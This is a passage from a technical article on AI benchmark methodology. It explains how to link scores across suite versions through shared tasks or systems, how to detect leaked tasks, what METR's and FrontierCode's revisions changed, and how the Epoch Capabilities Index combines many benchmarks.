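More elaborate methods also rely on earlier systems' results. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, choose questions whose results are closely related to the total score but not to one another, then use regression to predict that score. With results from 30 earlier models and 5% of the questions, their method predicted full scores more accurately than competing methods, but it performed poorly with results from very few models. Ndzomga also tried a method that picks tasks one at a time to predict earlier systems' scores as accurately as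 possible. Its average rank correlation was 0.842, compared with 0.910 for the simple 30% to 70% rule, because it fitted the earlier systems too closely. Tasks chosen this way may be poorly suited to a new leading system, which is the one evaluators most want to measure.

An evaluator can guard against this by running the full suite on each new top-scoring system and using the shortened one for weaker systems and routine updates. Ndzomga estimates that five to ten systems must run the full suite before a shortened version becomes reliable, and about 15 before the selection of tasks is stable. So an evaluator who expects to test only ten systems would save little or nothing.

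## Replacing tasks while keeping scores comparable

A suite needs new tasks from time to time, because the old ones become too easy, solutions leak and reviewers find faults. Each change alters what a score means. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 of FrontierCode, Cognition's coding suite, and 45.5% on version 2.0. Its score fell because the new tasks were harder. A model that scored 50% on version 2.0 would have beaten it, even though 50% is lower than Opus 5.5's score on version 1.1.

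Removing tasks has the same effect. If a suite has 100 tasks and an evaluator drops 20 that every system solves, a score of 80% becomes 75%. A combined index can also keep its name while its component tests change. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in two of its indices, so their values before and after the switch measure different things.

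Some revisions barely change scores. DeepSWE's June 2026 update kept all 113 tasks but removed unreliable tests and graded each solution in a clean environment. *DeepSWE v1.1* (aesincs, 2026) reports that pass rates and model rankings stayed close to those of the first version. Establishing this required running the same models on both versions.

### Linking through shared tasks or shared systems

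Suppose version 1 of a suite has 100 tasks. Version 2 keeps 40 of them and replaces the other 60 with harder ones. System P ran only on version 1 and system Q only on version 2.

| Tasks | Solved by P | Solved by Q |
|---|---|---|
| 60 old tasks, in version 1 only | 44 | not run |
| 40 shared tasks | 20 | 29 |
| 60 new tasks, in version 2 only | not run | 16 |
| Score | 64% | 45% |

P has the higher score, but Q did better on the tasks that both attempted. If the shared tasks are about equally difficult, the one-parameter model estimates a system's ability minus their difficulty as the natural logarithm of its successes divided by its failures. This gives ln(20/20) = 0 for P and ln(29/11) = 0.97 for Q, so Q is about one unit stronger. Q solved only 16 of the 60 new tasks, and ln(16/44) = −1.01, so those tasks are about one unit above Q's ability and two units harder than the shared ones.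 P should solve about seven of them and score 27% on version 2.

The link is weak with only 40 tasks. The 95% interval for Q's lead runs from about 0.04 to 1.9 units.

Now suppose the versions share no tasks, but system R scored 60% on version 1 and 40% on version 2. If the tasks within each version are about equally difficult, version 2 is ln(60/40) − ln(40/60) = 0.81 units harder. A system that scores 50% on version 2 should therefore score about 69% on version 1. Ge and colleagues similarly used shared models and scaffolds to place four coding suites on one scale.

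Shared tasks can link two versions of a suite only if their difficulty has stayed the same, which means the same instructions, tests, environment and budget, and no leaks. Shared systems can link them only if the systems, including their scaffolds, have stayed the same and the new version is harder by the same amount for every system. The increase in difficulty can vary widely between systems, as it does in FrontierCode. If its scores are treated as pass rates, which is only approximate because it gives partial credit, version 2.0 is about 0.4 units harder than version 1.1 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.3 units harder for the open-weight model Kimi K3. Linking the versions through only one of these models would therefore give a very different result from linking them through only the other.

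### When a shared task has leaked

Suppose ten of the 40 shared tasks were in Q's training data and Q solves all ten. It solves 22 of the other 30, as expected from its real ability, for a total of 32. Its estimated lead over P rises from 0.97 to ln(32/8) = 1.39 units.

The error then spreads to systems that never saw the leaked tasks. Q's results on the 60 new tasks have not changed, but Q now appears stronger, so those tasks are rated 2.4 units harder than the shared ones instead of 2.0. Any later system that solves half of the new tasks will get an ability of 2.4, and a chart that combines the two versions will overstate progress by 0.4 units.

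An evaluator can look for leaks by estimating the difficulty of each shared task separately from the old results and the new ones. A leaked task will seem to have become easier relative to the other shared tasks. One system's results give little evidence, since Q would solve any particular ten tasks about 4% of the time by luck. The evidence is stronger if several new systems all solve the same formerly difficult tasks. If all 40 tasks leaked, the evaluator would have no clean ones to compare them with, and the leak would look like a general rise in ability.

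A shared system that had seen the solutions to version 1 but not those to version 2 would make version 2 look harder than it is. Older shared systems help avoid this, because a model trained before both versions appeared cannot have memorised the solutions to either.

### METR's revision of its suite

METR's suite has a third link, because it measures difficulty by human working time, which does not depend on any AI system. Its January 2026 revision shows how much scores can still change. The revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR started with 170 tasks, added 73, removed 15 and updated 53. Of the updated tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new human time and 13 both. The 102 unchanged tasks make up less than half of the new suite.

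METR also moved from Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It re-estimated time horizons for 14 of the 33 models that had one on the old suite. Some of the others were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to their scaffolds. Seven models have directly comparable estimates.

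| Model | 50% horizon, old suite | 50% horizon, new suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

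METR attributes the changes mainly to the new set of tasks and random variation between runs, with a relatively small share due to the new software. It does not give a percentage for each, but for o3 it published horizons for all four combinations of old and new task sets and software.

| o3's 50% horizon | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| New tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

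Changing the tasks added 22 minutes to o3's time horizon under Vivaria and 41 under Inspect. Changing the software subtracted 16 minutes on the old tasks and added three on the new ones. The tasks had the larger effect on o3 whichever was changed first, as METR's account implies. Chance can also change an estimate substantially. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on the old tasks rose from 122 to 164 minutes when only the software changed, although METR's paired test found no significant difference between its task scores under the two systems.

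Nearly all the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, but those for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the likely reason is that the added tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. A chart that joined old estimates for early models to new estimates for recent ones would mix real progress with the effect of changing the suite. METR did combine the two sets of estimates for the whole period since 2019, because it had not rerun the earliest models, and it labelled the result a hybrid. The hybrid's doubling time stayed at about 196 days.

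In return, the new suite is more precise for strong models. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

### Does FrontierCode 2.0 measure more finely?

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. Its tasks come from 55% more repositories than before and include security patches and performance work. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, such as whether a system that fixes a bug in one place finds the same bug elsewhere. Cognition published scores for both versions and reports that the new one separates models more clearly.

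| Model | Score on 1.1 | Rank on 1.1 | Score on 2.0 | Rank on 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 1 | 45.5% | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 2 | 42.8% | 2 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 3 | 23.9% | 6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 4 | 28.6% | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 5 | 26.3% | 4 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 6 | 24.3% | 5 |

These six span 7.6 points on version 1.1 and 21.6 on version 2.0, a spread 2.8 times as wide. The precision of each comparison depends on the gap divided by its standard error, so version 2.0 measures more finely only if the standard errors grew by less than a factor of 2.8. In the toy suite, dropping uninformative tasks widened the gap without making the comparison any more precise.

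Cognition gives no error bars with the scores, but they can be roughly estimated. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the main score covers the 100 hardest of 150 tasks and averages five runs on each. With the task and run noise assumed in the earlier example (T = 0.03 and R = 0.09), the standard error of the gap between two models' scores is about 2.2 points, and the smallest gap detectable with 80% power is about six points. By that threshold, version 1.1 would separate Claude Opus 5.5 from Muse Wonder 1.0 but not from SWE-2.

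Most of the new spread on version 2.0 comes from a 14.2-point gap between the two leaders, which are 2.7 points apart, and the other four, which lie within 4.7 points of one another. That gap is probably real. If luck had produced much of the 7.6-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder 1.0 on version 1.1, the gap should have shrunk on new tasks, but it grew to 21.2 points. Results from a different suite support this. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports scores of 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.3% for SWE-2 on Terminal-Bench 4, although SWE-2 was slightly ahead on the easier Terminal-Bench 2.1. The order within each group is much less certain, because those gaps are still smaller than six points.

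To settle the question, Cognition could publish a paired confidence interval for every gap on both versions. The usual method would be to resample whole tasks, keeping all runs on each task together. Each resample should also choose each model's best reasoning effort again, because Cognition reports every model at its highest-scoring setting. With the same assumed noise, choosing the best of five equally good settings would raise a model's score by about one point, more than the gap between Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon on version 1.1.

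In a Hacker News discussion that streamer45 started about the first version of FrontierCode, a reader asked why the charts had no error bars when the hardest subset had only 50 tasks. A member of the FrontierCode team replied that each task has 20 to 40 grading criteria, and that reasonable intervals would take 50 or more runs. Neither point justifies leaving out error bars. Criteria for the same task form a cluster, so they don't count as separate tasks, and five runs are enough to calculate an interval, even if it is wide. Fifty runs would not remove the noise from having only 50 tasks. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* claims that its ranking is the most accurate available because its graders make fewer mistakes, but better grading removes only one source of error.

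Cognition also sells SWE-2, so it has a commercial interest in the ranking, but SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth on the new version. A company that compares training methods on its own suite can gradually fit a model to that suite, even without training on the tasks, and the model would then do worse on new tasks. But SWE-2 may instead be weaker at the added kinds of work, and part of the fall could be luck, since it led Grok 4.7 by only 2.4 points on version 1.1.

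### Retiring tasks and freezing difficulties

Once evaluators have estimated the difficulty of every task, they can freeze those estimates and use them to score new systems, so published scores don't change when a new system arrives. But errors in the estimates also remain, especially for the hardest tasks, whose estimates are based on very few successes. Re-estimating the difficulties corrects these errors but changes old scores.

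GIM, the suite of 820 general reasoning problems that weights each problem by its discrimination, keeps its estimates of the problems' parameters fixed between releases. To test whether this is safe, Patel and colleagues removed each of 47 model configurations in turn, re-estimated the parameters from the rest, and used the new values to score the configuration they had removed. No configuration's estimated ability changed by more than 0.063 units, on a scale where the configurations span about three units. But the 47 configurations came from only 22 models, so most were scored using parameters estimated partly from other configurations of the same model. The test therefore gives less assurance about a new generation of models.

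GIM's retirement rule mainly covers leaks. If there is credible evidence that models have memorised a public problem, the team plans to retire it, recalibrate the remaining problems and rescore the whole leaderboard. Each release has a version label, so anyone publishing a score can state which problems and estimates it is based on.

To find such leaks, Patel and colleagues released 615 problems and kept 205 private. A model that had trained on the public problems should do better on them than on the private ones. The team tested every model before releasing any problems, so their results show how much scores on the two sets differ without leaks. The difference was typically 0.13 units, and above 0.45 for one model in twenty.

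They intend to flag a model for review if the difference exceeds two standard errors. This threshold may be too low. Most of their 95% intervals for the full suite are about ±0.05, which implies a threshold of about 0.12 if public and private problems are equally informative. More than half of the models would have exceeded that before any problem was public. A threshold based on the differences seen before release would raise fewer false alarms.

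Retiring a task because every leading system solves it can remove one of the few tasks that allow comparison with older systems. An evaluator can drop such a task from the main score and still run it occasionally. Running old and new tasks side by side works best before every current system solves the old ones, because after that the results set only an upper limit on how difficult the old tasks are.

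### Joining many benchmarks in one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same linking to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks and compares the difficulty of those that the same models have taken. It uses the two-parameter model with benchmarks in place of tasks, and calls a benchmark's discrimination its slope. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Those two scores therefore indicate the same capability, so the index can compare models that have no benchmark in common. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of capability.

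Epoch AI fixes the scale of its index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models, and that distance is an estimate. If new data showed it to be 5% larger, a model at 170 would drop to about 168 although its own results had not changed. Epoch AI warns that values may shift slightly in this way at each update, so anyone who quotes an index value should give its date.

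The index treats FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0 as separate benchmarks, which is the safe way to handle a new version because each can then have its own difficulty, slope and noise. A steeper slope makes FrontierCode 2.0 a finer measure only if the noise has not risen in proportion.

Linking cannot correct bias in the scores that go into the index. If a company tunes its models to popular benchmarks, the index will overestimate those models. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more, which would make the gap between open-weight and closed models look too small. Companies may also publish only their better results. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, leaves like-for-like scores to future work. A model's score on a coding suite can change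 by more than ten points depending on the scaffold, but the index gives each model only one capability estimate.

A single scale also hides differences in skill, so a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its field. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for each model to address this. Estimating more abilities requires more data, however, and many models have results on only a few benchmarks.

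There can also be too few links between datasets. Anthropic adapted the index for its own use and added many internal benchmarks. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's values are not comparable with Epoch AI's, even though both come from the same method, because too few results connect the internal and public data.

### Public, private and refreshed tasks

Public tasks let outsiders rerun old systems, find faults and check the link between old and new scores, but they are the most likely to leak. A FrontierCode team member predicted in June 2026 that FrontierCode's main score would pass 80% in less than a year because its tasks come from open-source projects.

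Private tasks make better long-term links because their difficulty is less likely to change. They are not completely safe, since testing a closed model means sending them to its developer. GIM relies on agreements that forbid training on its private tasks. A bigger problem is that outsiders can't inspect private tasks, and there are often too few of them. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a suite built on companies' private code, with eight configurations and 640 runs in all but only ten tasks. With eight runs per task and the noise assumed above, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 18 points or more. Epoch AI holds back three of the 25 programs in MirrorCode, the suite in which systems reimplement programs. Comparing the 22 public programs with the three private ones would reveal only a very large leak.

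Another way to limit leaks is to keep replacing tasks before models can train on them. If no tasks carry over, each version has to be linked to the last by running the same systems on both, and the errors in these links accumulate. In the example with system R, one run on each of 100 tasks per version gives the link a standard error of 0.29 units. After four refreshes, each linked with fresh runs, the standard error between the first version and the last doubles to 0.58. An error of that size could make a 50% chance of solving a task look like a 64% chance. Running more shared systems reduces the error at each step, but companies withdraw old models, so the same ones are rarely available throughout.

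Keeping a fixed set of private tasks in every version avoids this build-up, because each version then links directly to the first. The public tasks can change as needed, and outsiders can still inspect them. Even the private set will eventually become too easy, so the designer has to add harder private tasks while the leading systems still fail some of the old ones.
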